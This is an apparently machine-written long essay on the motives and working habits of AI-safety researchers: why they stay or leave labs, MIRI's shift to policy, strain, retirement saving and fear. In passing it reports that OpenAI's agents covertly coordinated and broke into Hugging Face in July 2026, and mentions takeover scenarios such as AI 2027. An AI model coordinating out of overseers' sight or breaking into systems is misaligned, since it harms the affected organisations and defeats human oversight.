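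The same problem can affect education on a smaller scale. Mahajan has stopped going to lectures and spends most of his time in the research building, because every hour now seems too valuable to waste. A 51-year-old part-time professor replied that Mahajan was extremely likely to have his thirties and many decades after that. The professor encouraged his ambition but warned that people who skip the foundations of a subject can think they understand it when they don't. That would be a problem for a researcher even if only a few years were left.

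## Why people stay, slow down or leave

Expecting the worst hasn't stopped Bloom or Duleba from working on AI risk. Most people in their position would probably say that their work might help, or that they owe it to others to try. Those may be good reasons, but a person's actual reason for staying in a job can be different, such as her salary or friends who would be disappointed if she left.

People can't always tell why they stay, slow down or leave. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Choosing a career takes much more thought, so a researcher's account of her reasons deserves more trust, but it is still worth comparing with what she does.

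### What each explanation predicts

A researcher's reasons for working on AI risk become clearer when she decides that her own work no longer helps, either because the problem is hopeless or because other people are handling it. A fall in humanity's odds is a poor test of those reasons, because someone who accepts the expected-value argument may have good reason to continue at 50% and also at 1%.

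| What keeps her working | What she does when she decides the work no longer helps | What would make her leave |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the argument | Moves to something more useful | A better use of her time |
| Identity and friendships | Stays, perhaps keeping her doubts to herself | Friends leaving or changing their minds |
| Interest in the work | Stays while the problems are absorbing | A duller role |
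| Pay and status | Stays | A better offer, or shares she can sell |
| Past investment | Stays, especially soon after a big sacrifice | Time, or a job that uses the same skills |
| Relief from fear | Stays busy with anything that feels like fighting the danger | Feeling safe, or finding relief elsewhere |

Most people have several of these motives at once. Igor Ivanov is a psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety and also works on AI governance. In a dialogue with Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, he says that he believes he can change something, that he is an anxious person, and that the work is "a lot of fun". Meindertsma doesn't enjoy his work and would rather be writing databases, but he feels responsible. If both men decided their work was useless, interest might keep Ivanov going for longer.

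Interest can also affect what people work on. *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that most safety researchers choose problems because they are easy, not because humanity's survival is likely to depend on them. If so, regular small successes could keep someone motivated for years without reducing the risk.

Past investment probably matters most soon after a sacrifice. In a 1985 experiment, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. People who had paid full price went to more plays than those with discounts in the first half of the season, but not in the second. Prometheus, a LessWrong user, had planned since 2015 to work on AI and quit a cybersecurity job in 2022 to do so on a grant. Someone who has just done that would find it especially hard to admit that a project was making no progress.

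The evidence is mixed on whether working on AI risk relieves people's fear of it. Meindertsma considers acting against the danger a way of coping with it, as denial is for other people. But when Ivanov was too ill to work for a couple of months, he noticed he thought about AI risk less. If work had been easing his fear, stopping should have made it worse, though the illness may have given him something else to worry about.

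### A famous study that no longer helps

The best-known account of people who persist despite contrary evidence is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The researchers joined or sent observers into a small American group that expected a great flood in December 1954 and hoped flying saucers would rescue its members. According to the book, the failed prediction made committed members more eager to win converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. New converts supposedly eased that discomfort.

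*When Prophecy Fails* can't support the prediction that people in AI safety will become more committed if their forecasts fail. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to show that the group had been seeking converts before the predicted date and that its members soon gave up the belief. He also found that the researchers had interfered with the group, with Riecken posing as a spiritual authority.

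Other evidence for dissonance has weakened too. In 2024 David Vaidis and his colleagues repeated a standard experiment in 39 laboratories, asking people to write an essay arguing against their own opinion. The theory predicted that those who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than the others, but the experiment didn't find this difference. People may still protect beliefs that matter to them, but the study of a flying saucer group is not a good reason to assume that AI pessimists do.

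### Leaving because the problem looks solvable

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, as you would expect of someone who did the work because he believed the argument for it. According to Transformer, he had worked at two safety organisations, FAR.AI and Redwood Research, so he left despite having built up skills for the field and presumably having friends in it.

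The researcher in *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* had a belief similar to Garriga-Alonso's, but people around him kept telling him to carry on for the sake of the last 1%. The post warns that the social circle around AI risk makes it harder for people to change their minds. If this is right, some researchers who agree with Garriga-Alonso are still in their jobs.

This limits what we can learn from his departure. Suppose that after such a change of mind, someone who works because of the argument has a 50% chance of leaving, and someone who works for other reasons has a 5% chance. His leaving is then ten times as likely if the argument motivated him than if something else did. But if 20 researchers reached his conclusion and 19 quietly stayed, other motives would explain the group's behaviour better, and the public might still hear only about him.

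People also leave because they have to. In the discussion of *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a commenter asked Philip, who had stopped training for AI safety, whether he had failed to find more funding or had worried that he wasn't good enough. A count of departures would not distinguish between these reasons.

### Leaving because it doesn't

Jacob Coxon worked on training more capable models, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026, and was not a safety researcher. His resignation is therefore evidence about why people build a technology they fear, but it is little help in explaining why people keep trying to make it safe.

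Pay can't explain when he left. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still had a financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares, but someone who cared only about money would have stayed until the first Anthropic shares vested in November.

New York Magazine interviewed Coxon and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for an article published in October. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, an account of the interviews in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), Coxon's job at first felt much like other mathematical research, and he left questions of strategy to other people. Later he became frightened of the models he would soon be helping to train. He decided to leave after a conversation about Anthropic's plans for the coming year. He had expected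 society to be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close, but some of the people he spoke to no longer expected regulation or an international agreement to arrive in time.

So Coxon seems to have lost confidence in the plan more than he revised his p(doom). He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners. He also told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, that he didn't want to take part. That would be a reason to leave even if leaving changed nothing, and George, the chemist who turned down weapons research, could have given the same one.

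Two colleagues agreed with much of what Coxon wrote and stayed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. Fear alone would make senior staff the first to leave, but they also tend to have the most influence, which is the best reason to stay, and the most shares, which are the most obvious ulterior motive for staying.

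People who leave lose more than money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told New York Magazine about a researcher who said he was nobody now and asked who would protect him. Coxon said that staying at a lab is partly a way to cope with feeling powerless, because an employee can at least watch the next model being trained. This supports relief as an explanation for why people stay, though Coxon said it after deciding to leave.

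Kokotajlo's conduct suggests that money was not his main motive. TIME reports that he refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, even though he had about $2 million in equity at stake. He eventually kept the equity, but his motive should be judged by what he expected when he refused.

Belief in the argument can also depend on the other explanations. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes a junior job he took at the company in October 2022. Within weeks he doubted that its main approach to alignment would work on much more capable systems. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders took criticism well, so he kept going. By December a friend could see he was unhappy. He felt the work wasn't what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments, and he decided he needed to work harder and find better ones.

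Vendrov stayed partly because of an argument, but he might have resisted the same argument from people he admired less. He recalls a lunch where someone said everybody was there because of existential risk, and a teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. Vendrov warns that he is reconstructing these conversations from memory and that emotional moments are easier to remember, so his account is better evidence of how motives can mix than of how common each one was at Anthropic.

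### Whether to stay at a company one thinks reckless

People who stay at a company they consider reckless often argue like this:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not I help.
2. If I leave, someone less careful will take my place.
3. If I stay, I can make the company safer.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes that many AI researchers think a system that could end humanity could also save it. If somebody is going to build one anyway, a careful person might even be obliged to try to build it first.

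It is often true that someone else would take the job, but people tend to apply this argument unevenly. Someone who discounts the harm she does because a replacement would have done it has to discount the good in the same way. Suppose an engineer would speed up a company's next model by ten days, and the next-best candidate would speed it up by nine. By taking the job, she hastens the model by only one day. But if she would also catch a serious safety flaw that the other candidate had an 80% chance of catching, she raises the chance of catching it by only 20 percentage points.

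The premises are also in tension. An engineer who is easy to replace has little power over the company, while one who is hard to replace may have a lot of influence but would also slow the company down by leaving. The argument works best for someone whose technical work is easy to replace but whose judgment on safety isn't, and she needs some evidence that her managers listen to that judgment.

Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI's rebellion phase* that a few elite scientists have challenged executives and shaped policy at OpenAI and other leading companies, which need their rare skills. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, partly because of these concerns. But on 28 August OpenAI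 began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Several people who left say that influence from within mostly didn't work. Kokotajlo told New York Magazine that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening, agreeing and then doing nothing. Fortune (2024) reported his estimate that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16 within months, as people gave up one by one.

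David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 model releases. He says he and his colleagues were so busy with successive releases that they had little time to consider fundamental changes. Even with sympathetic managers, an employee can change very little if each deadline leaves her time only to check the next model. Robinson argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

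Kokotajlo's most general objection is to what he calls moral debt. Companies say they must first gain power and credibility so they can use them for good later, but they gain that power by advancing a technology they consider dangerous. Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks OpenAI justifies continuing to build AI by stressing its benefits and playing down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic does so by stressing the dangers and the irresponsibility of its rivals.

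Building good models now to gain influence for later can be reasonable, since a company without them would have little say over how others build theirs. But there will always be a rival, so the company can always find a reason to wait before using its influence. An employee who finds the argument convincing could decide in advance what would make her leave. For example, she might resign if the company released a model that had failed its own safety tests, or if two years passed without any change she had argued for. She could give the list to a friend outside the company, who would more easily notice if she was making excuses to stay.

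Critics also question whether safety work itself does good. *What just happened?* argues that no widely used definition of "alignment research" picks out work that is robustly good for the world. Taking a job on a safety team therefore doesn't guarantee that one's work will help. But if every careful person refused such jobs, the companies building the most powerful systems would have nobody trying to align those systems.

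The plea *Do you work at an AI lab?* tells employees across the industry that they can prevent the catastrophe by quitting. That might be true if most of them quit together, but each can decide only for herself, and one resignation does little unless she is hard to replace or other people notice. Someone who resigns can't count on being noticed. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar post in 2024 had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post in February 2026 had about a million in two days. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Sharma wrote that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he didn't say exactly why he was leaving.

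New York Magazine's eight interviewees left in different years and for different reasons, so their departures shouldn't all be attributed to despair. Some feared losing control of AI, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study job losses better from outside. Several still work on the same problems. Miles Brundage, for example, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to audit AI companies.

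The interviews also can't show how often influence from within succeeds. Someone who has quietly persuaded a company to delay a model is probably still there, and a confidentiality agreement may stop her from talking about it. People who leave and people who stay both have a motive to judge the value of staying in a way that justifies their choice. The leavers' accounts are most useful for specific claims that others can check, such as whether a company changed a policy after its staff objected.

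### Workload, fear and the evidence on strain

*우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, summarises a September 2026 Financial Times report on staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models. According to the report, several employees had taken leave or received professional counselling for psychological difficulties. Four sources blamed intense testing before new models came out and the alarming speed at which the technology was spreading and improving.

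Overwork and fear are different problems, although one can make the other worse. If the main cause is workload, people should recover when the tests are over, and hiring more testers should help. If it is fear, a quiet month might not help, and strain should rise with bad news rather than with deadlines. Faster progress produces both more tests and more frightening results, so it is hard to tell from outside which is the main cause. The word "several" is also too vague to show whether the institute's employees have more sickness than those at other workplaces with similar deadlines.

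Vendrov's account shows how hard it can be to tell how much of even one person's strain comes from AI risk. He joined Anthropic after a long relationship had ended, and he was still a little burned out from running a startup. When he complained that he couldn't work on projects he believed in, his manager suggested working longer hours to fit them in. He fell very ill over Christmas. Later he lay awake worrying that his company was building "a billion traumatized bureaucrats", a fear about the future but not about extinction.

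Ivanov says that most of his clients from AI safety are anxious about existential risk. Some fear for their children, and others fear endless suffering. The importance of their job makes some so anxious that they can't work, which makes them more anxious. People who see a therapist aren't typical of the field, so we can't infer from his clients how common these problems are.

There seems to be no adequate survey of wellbeing among AI safety researchers. A good one would need a known group of people to sample from, a standard measure of burnout and a comparison group with similar hours and pay, such as engineers at other fast-growing companies. It would measure workload and p(doom) separately and follow people for several years, including those who left the field. If it excluded those who left, the field could look healthier simply because the people who suffered most had gone.

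### How hard to work when the odds are poor

Strain is a reason to slow down, and so are poor odds of survival, because the value of an hour of work depends on those odds. Yudkowsky worked hardest when humanity's chances looked near even and eased off later, and Bloom would do much the same. The same small increase in the log-odds of survival raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 1%.

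In practice a researcher can't be sure when her work will count most. Suppose she can work 45 hours a week for two years. Alternatively, she can work 60 hours a week in one year and, because she needs to rest, 30 hours in the other. In one of the years an hour is worth 25 points, and in the other it is worth one. Her average weekly output in each year, added together, would be:

- working steadily: 45 × 25 + 45 × 1 = 1,170 points
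- working hardest in the right year: 60 × 25 + 30 × 1 = 1,530 points
- working hardest in the wrong year: 60 × 1 + 30 × 25 = 810 points

If she has a 50% chance of choosing the right year, working unevenly also averages 1,170 points, so she gains nothing. If the hard year would leave her able to work only 20 hours a week in the other year, she should be at least 64% sure of her timing before she tries it.

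The example favors long hours, because it treats the sixtieth hour of the week as no less productive than the first. In a 2014 study of British munitions workers in the First World War, John Pencavel found that people who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than those who worked 56. Research is very different from making shells, but tired researchers also make mistakes, and a mistake in a safety test can be worse than not running the test.

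Having little time left can be a reason to work harder or to stop. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge raises the question of why someone who expects AI to transform the world within six months, whatever they do, would spend those months working 100-hour weeks instead of going home to their family. That is a good question for anyone whose work can't affect the outcome, but a safety researcher who thinks the next six months are critical and that her project could still matter has a strong reason to work hard now and rest afterwards.

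A person can also learn about her motives from how her hours change. If she works because of the argument for acting, she should do less when she decides that her effort achieves less, whereas if she works to control her fear, she will probably do more as she becomes more frightened. Someone who has just cut her estimate of success from 30% to 1% and started coming in at weekends has reason to ask whether she has anything useful to do there.

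## How expecting failure changes the field's work and habits

A researcher who decides that her project has little chance of working can cut her hours or look for another job. An organisation finds it harder to change course because it has staff, donors and a reputation tied to its old plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lost faith in its technical research after almost two decades and now spends most of its effort trying to persuade governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

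### How MIRI changed its plan

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided he was wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to making such AI safe. Soares (2015) described it as a nonprofit working on the technical obstacles to beneficial AI. Its fundraiser that summer raised $631,957 from 263 donors, a record for MIRI at the time.

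In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious programme that relied heavily on engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme had largely failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

In 2023, GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff enough to make them think even less time was left. The public also took warnings about extinction more seriously than the staff had expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. These developments led MIRI to announce in early 2024 that policy and communication would probably come before research. Its leaders thought this plan was very unlikely to save humanity, but they thought every other plan they knew of was even less likely to succeed.

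That argument depends only on which plan is more likely to work, so the low odds of a treaty don't refute it. Suppose MIRI gave its research a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and its campaigning a 1 in 1,000 chance. Switching to campaigning would make MIRI ten times as likely to succeed, though it would still almost certainly fail.

Some people disputed the ranking. One MIRI researcher thought the organisation was better at research than at campaigning, and that technical evidence aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical work. That work would have failed anyway if MIRI is right about how little time is left, but if it is wrong, it may have talked people out of work that humanity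 needed.

### The book and what followed

By the end of 2024 MIRI had scaled back its alignment research and was hiring for communications and technical governance. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a separate introduction from MIRI, set out a similar case in five steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at human ability.
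2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
3. They will very probably be the wrong goals.
4. Building such a system would be lethally dangerous.
5. Governments can still prevent the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive policy.

The third step depends partly on how companies make these systems. They train a model on vast amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so MIRI thinks they can't choose what goals it will end up with. The fifth step explains why people who expect extinction would still write a book.

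*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller. In a post of the same name for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January.

MIRI aims for a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI, according to its June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing* (2026). Its governance researchers have drafted a sample treaty and had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. Its writers run AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots. They hope people who come for those subjects will stay for the argument about extinction. According to a web summary of *MIRI newsletter 125*, the communications team has grown from five people to thirteen, but the summary gets the name of MIRI's chief executive wrong, so these figures may also be unreliable.

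Donors responded slowly at first. MIRI (2025) aimed to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser for six years. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured $1.6 million in matching funds. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors contributed, 195 of them new. MIRI would have had many new donors anyway after six years without a fundraiser, so the new strategy may not have attracted them. Early in 2026 one donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. With a budget of about $8 million a year, those two gifts would pay for roughly 19 months.

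### Organisations that kept doing research

Leike's team at Anthropic stays with technical work because its members think it can succeed in time. Redwood Research is a less clear case. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, who sees perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will have killed or enslaved people or otherwise ended normal life. But his colleague Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, which is a good reason to continue whatever the current odds.

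An organisation's research programme doesn't show how likely it thinks success is, either. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants to do for AI what its founders did in cryptography, where researchers define exactly what "secure" means and then build systems they can prove secure under stated assumptions. RESI doesn't estimate its chance of success. It also counts proofs that something can't be done as progress, so its work could be useful even to someone who suspects that Yampolskiy is right.

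By late 2026 some people wanted much of the field to follow MIRI. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 unless something slows it down. He argues that most non-technical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that will take too long to work, and should spend the next 6 to 12 months trying to get a pause from AI companies or the state of California. He thinks they should also lobby Washington if there is an incident about ten times as serious as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. He wants many technical researchers to measure how far AI has automated its own development and investigate what has already gone wrong, and some to keep working on alignment in case no pause comes.

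This advice is sensible if his dates are right. But if superintelligence is ten years away, following it would lead the field to drop slower projects, such as training new researchers, that would have had time to produce results.

### Habits and their purposes

People in AI safety often tell one another their p(doom). Comparing numbers quickly shows whether two people disagree, and anyone who has given a number can later check whether they changed it. The habit has spread beyond the field. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the people present for their p(doom).

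MIRI's leaders say plainly that they expect extinction because they think this will make it easier for other people to discuss. Wennerberg thinks safety researchers often get the tone wrong. He complains that Hubinger announced his estimate of more than 10% as though it were a fun fact, while Shlegeris and the forecasters he was discussing hedged theirs dryly. A listener might reasonably wonder whether Hubinger or Shlegeris meant what he said.

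Distrust of reassuring plans is meant to guard against the comforting assumptions that Yudkowsky warned about in 2022, and it is strongest among people around MIRI. Karnofsky and Dalrymple, who have both worked on AI risk for years, are much more willing to believe that ordinary precautions could be enough.

The Secular Solstice gives people a chance to face the danger together. Raymond Arnold organised the first in New York in 2011, and groups in several countries now hold one each December. Participants sing and listen to speeches while the room gradually gets darker, then bring the lights back. Duleba gave her advice on grief at one of these gatherings. Many people come for the music or to see friends, so attendance is a poor measure of how many expect a catastrophe. PauseAI UK also holds social events, and says the sense of community they create keeps people active for months and years.

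Some people have stopped saving for retirement. Nate Soares told a podcast that he hasn't paid into his 401(k) for a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, though he says this isn't inevitable and he does all he can to prevent it. His decision may help convince people that he is sincere, because it will cost him money if he is wrong.

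It has probably cost him something already. If he had put away $10,000 a year for the past ten years and earned 5% a year after inflation, he would now have about $126,000. But a bad result doesn't prove that the choice was unreasonable. Consider a 35-year-old who can save $1,000, which would grow to about $4,320 in 30 years at the same rate. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody will be alive to spend it, the average payout is

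0.2 × $4,320 = $864,

which is less than she could spend today. But the money might be worth much more to her when she no longer has a salary, and if her employer matched her contribution, the average would double to $1,728. Her calculation also depends on what survival would be like. She might not need savings if AI made everyone rich, but she would need them badly if it took her job and made only its owners rich.

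In November, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, and the first two people to reply both favoured saving. One wrote that someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. Two replies and one famous example are too few to show how common it is to stop saving. Most evidence about the field's customs has the same limitation, because people who behave unusually attract more attention than those who don't.

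### Fear as a way to recruit effort

Valentine had already argued that much of the terror about AI comes from older pain. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (June 2025), he writes that people around LessWrong have used the same basic strategy for two decades, frightening others into giving money, doing research or frightening more people. He thinks this makes sense in a burning house, where everyone needs to get out at once, but that in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, it leaves people exhausted and scared without making them safer.

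Valentine also thinks fear has made people behave badly. He has seen them deceive others about what a project was for and treat outsiders as if they hardly counted as people. He admits he hasn't always behaved well himself. Some of the field's work may also have backfired. Valentine helped start an organisation that taught reasoning skills, and he thinks its main contribution to AI may have been helping to inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI.

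Some readers disagreed with Valentine. One said he had worked about as hard as he could since 2015 and would do the same if he had 15 more years. He attributed his occasional burnout to his working environment and to what he called psychological mistakes. Another agreed that people were acting out of fear and burning out, but thought Valentine had the timing backwards and that it would be better to rest in 2025 and work hardest as the danger got close.

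Fear could also make it hard for people to accept good news. In her Asterisk review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier pointed out that in 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about hand-coded systems and saw little potential in neural networks. Companies then built AI out of neural networks and trained it on human writing, but he and Soares reached the same conclusion as before. Collier thought this showed they were unable to revise their views.

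A MIRI employee replied that the argument had always depended on how capable the system is and whether people can control its goals, not on how anyone built it. He compared this to a game against a strong chess program, where nobody can predict the moves but everyone knows the program will win. Soares makes the same comparison with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as the opponent.

This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency. But people are confident about Carlsen because they have seen him win thousands of games, and nobody has seen a contest with a superintelligence. Also, when an argument applies to every possible design, few discoveries could prove it wrong before someone builds a superintelligence.

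People who fear AI sometimes become more hopeful. Dalrymple cut his p(doom) sharply. Kokotajlo helped write AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and, in one version, kills almost everyone. A few months later he said that he now expected AGI about a year later than before, and that this change had been "really nice, psychologically". Even MIRI's leaders wrote, when they changed strategy, that the situation looked a little less bleak than it had a year earlier. But Kokotajlo's change was about when AGI would arrive, and someone can move that date repeatedly without becoming less sure of what will happen afterwards.

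### Is 2028 the right time to reconsider?

Valentine feared that disaster would always seem a few years away. He compared this to a Shepard tone, a looped sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. He therefore proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt much as it had in 2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

The main objection was that hardly anyone had predicted a disaster by then. One commenter thought most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the likeliest period. When MIRI polled its researchers in 2023, their median forecast for AGI was nine years away, or 2032. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by the start of 2028 and a 90% chance within 20 years. If 2028 arrives without it, her figure for the 20 years should fall only to

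(0.90 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 87.5%.

Another commenter added that a few quiet years would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but very little evidence about how dangerous it will be.

January 2028 already seems unlikely to look like 2025, though it is still more than a year away. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, after communicating and cooperating with one another in ways that *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as covert. In November the evaluation group METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Jurkovic cites Greenblatt's calculation that AI 2027, a scenario many people had thought too fast, had placed that degree of acceleration around March 2027, about four months later than it happened. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet its own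 definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

Valentine could reply that he expected things to look worse. He said in the comments that his question was how to tell whether the danger was growing or people were only becoming more distressed. More alarm among safety researchers wouldn't settle that question, but a break-in at a company outside their movement is much harder to attribute to their emotions. Anthropic's warning is weaker evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, and rapid progress also appeals to investors.

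So the condition for his pause will probably not be met. But his criticism of what fear does to people doesn't depend on that condition, and it may matter more if the danger is real, because a field with only a year or two left needs members who aren't exhausted or lying to one another.

He would also like them to describe a future they want as well as the one they fear. He compares this to taking a toxic marker from a toddler, which is easier if you offer a whisk in exchange. For the same reason, a treaty that only forbids something may win less support.

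### Activity that looks like progress

People who badly want to act may settle for results they can count, such as audience size, but a campaign can reach millions of people without delaying any training runs. MIRI's June newsletter reports that a clip of Soares went viral on TikTok and that a documentary featuring two of its staff sold around 80,000 tickets in about ten days. It also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said in April that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat to humanity.

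MIRI says its goal is an adequate response to the danger, and that media coverage is only a means to it. Measures closer to that goal are more informative but harder to collect. For example, MIRI surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after Soares spoke, but people persuaded by a talk may return to their earlier views within a month.

PauseAI UK has a closer example. In 2025 British MPs signed a public letter urging Google DeepMind to keep its safety commitments. The company hadn't given the UK AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, but a couple of months after the letter it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may not have been the reason, but the government's testers got early access, which they needed.

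Insisting on measurable results can also do harm, because it favours small, safe projects. A sceptical donor asked MIRI which of its past projects had succeeded and how it could tell. An employee answered that MIRI tries many unusual things, each with a small chance of a large effect. He considered MIRI's book a great success, and he thought a research push that produced essentially nothing had still been the right bet.

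That can be true of a long shot, but an organisation could say it about any failure. The employee added that MIRI's staff tend to be about right when they estimate a project's chance of working. If MIRI published those estimates before each project started, donors could check them without asking it to drop its riskier ideas.

### The comparison with religion

Some scholars think this outlook resembles religious belief in the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared the hopes of roboticists and futurists with those of ancient Jewish and Christian writers. Both groups expected a perfect world to replace this flawed one, where people would live forever in new bodies or, for the futurists, in machines. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied groups interested in superintelligence and found both hope and despair about the world to come.

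The comparison helps to explain why the same people often hold both extreme hopes and extreme fears. Bloom's hope of a vastly longer life, for instance, replaced a religious faith he had lost. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of superintelligence, but MIRI has said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built it. They hope that people will first make themselves more intelligent and then solve alignment. People might become more intelligent by copying their minds into computers, an idea familiar to Geraci's futurists.

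Expecting the world to change completely also explains some of the field's customs. It gives people a reason to meet, sing about the change, warn others and care less about pensions, whether they expect the change to come from God or from AI. Some of them use religious language themselves. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* calls the people who expect AI to transform everything within a few years "engineers and prophets".

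Despite some similarities, pessimists about AI differ from religious believers in the apocalypse in two ways. They expect to die along with everyone else, whereas religious believers have often expected to be saved while others perished. Many also spend their careers trying to prevent the disaster they predict, which religious believers have often thought nobody could do.

None of this shows whether they are mistaken. Valentine's parents grew up with warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and later watched people panic about overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug. When they hear about a new threat, they think "this again". Repeated false alarms are a good reason to ask for strong evidence before believing the next warning. But one person who answered Annapurna remembered that Y2K could have gone badly if programmers hadn't worked hard to fix it. And the record of extinction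 predictions can't include a correct one, because nobody would be left to write it down.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about AI risk, opens with physicists in 1945 wondering whether the first atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, a fear that sounds like something from the Book of Revelation. They used laws they understood well to work out whether the reaction could sustain itself, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Whether the idea resembled a religious one didn't decide the question. Nobody yet understands AI well enough to do the same kind of calculation for a superintelligence.

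## Who joins and who is put off

MIRI warns the public about extinction mainly to get governments to act, but its audience includes students and engineers choosing a career. A warning that humanity will probably fail could lead them to work on AI risk or to decide that such work is pointless.

Pessimism about AI risk seems to have drawn some people into alignment research and discouraged others in spring 2022. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, an advice post on LessWrong, mentions people deciding to enter the field in the two weeks after Yudkowsky wrote about dying with dignity. One reader of Yudkowsky's post resolved to work on alignment himself, while a leading alignment researcher lost some motivation. Ladish, who reported the researcher's reaction in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, was fairly sure the effect was real but didn't know how large it was.

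The reader learned that nobody had a plan, which meant there was room for him, while the researcher already had plans and kept hearing that they wouldn't work. If that pattern is common, blunt pessimism attracts newcomers and discourages the people who would have to train them. But AI companies had also published impressive results that fortnight, so some of the newcomers may have been reacting to those.

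Other readers were stuck. One had followed the subject for years and could explain some of the technical problems, but couldn't tell which experts to believe. They felt people on the forum were telling them to quit their job, take out loans and rush through a degree in machine learning. Another didn't trust their own alarm, because they thought the right blogs could make them just as worried about hyperinflation or animal suffering. One person who replied recommended giving up work and enjoying the sunshine. Several others pointed out that grants could pay for training, that many useful jobs didn't require a degree in machine learning, and that charities offered free careers advice.

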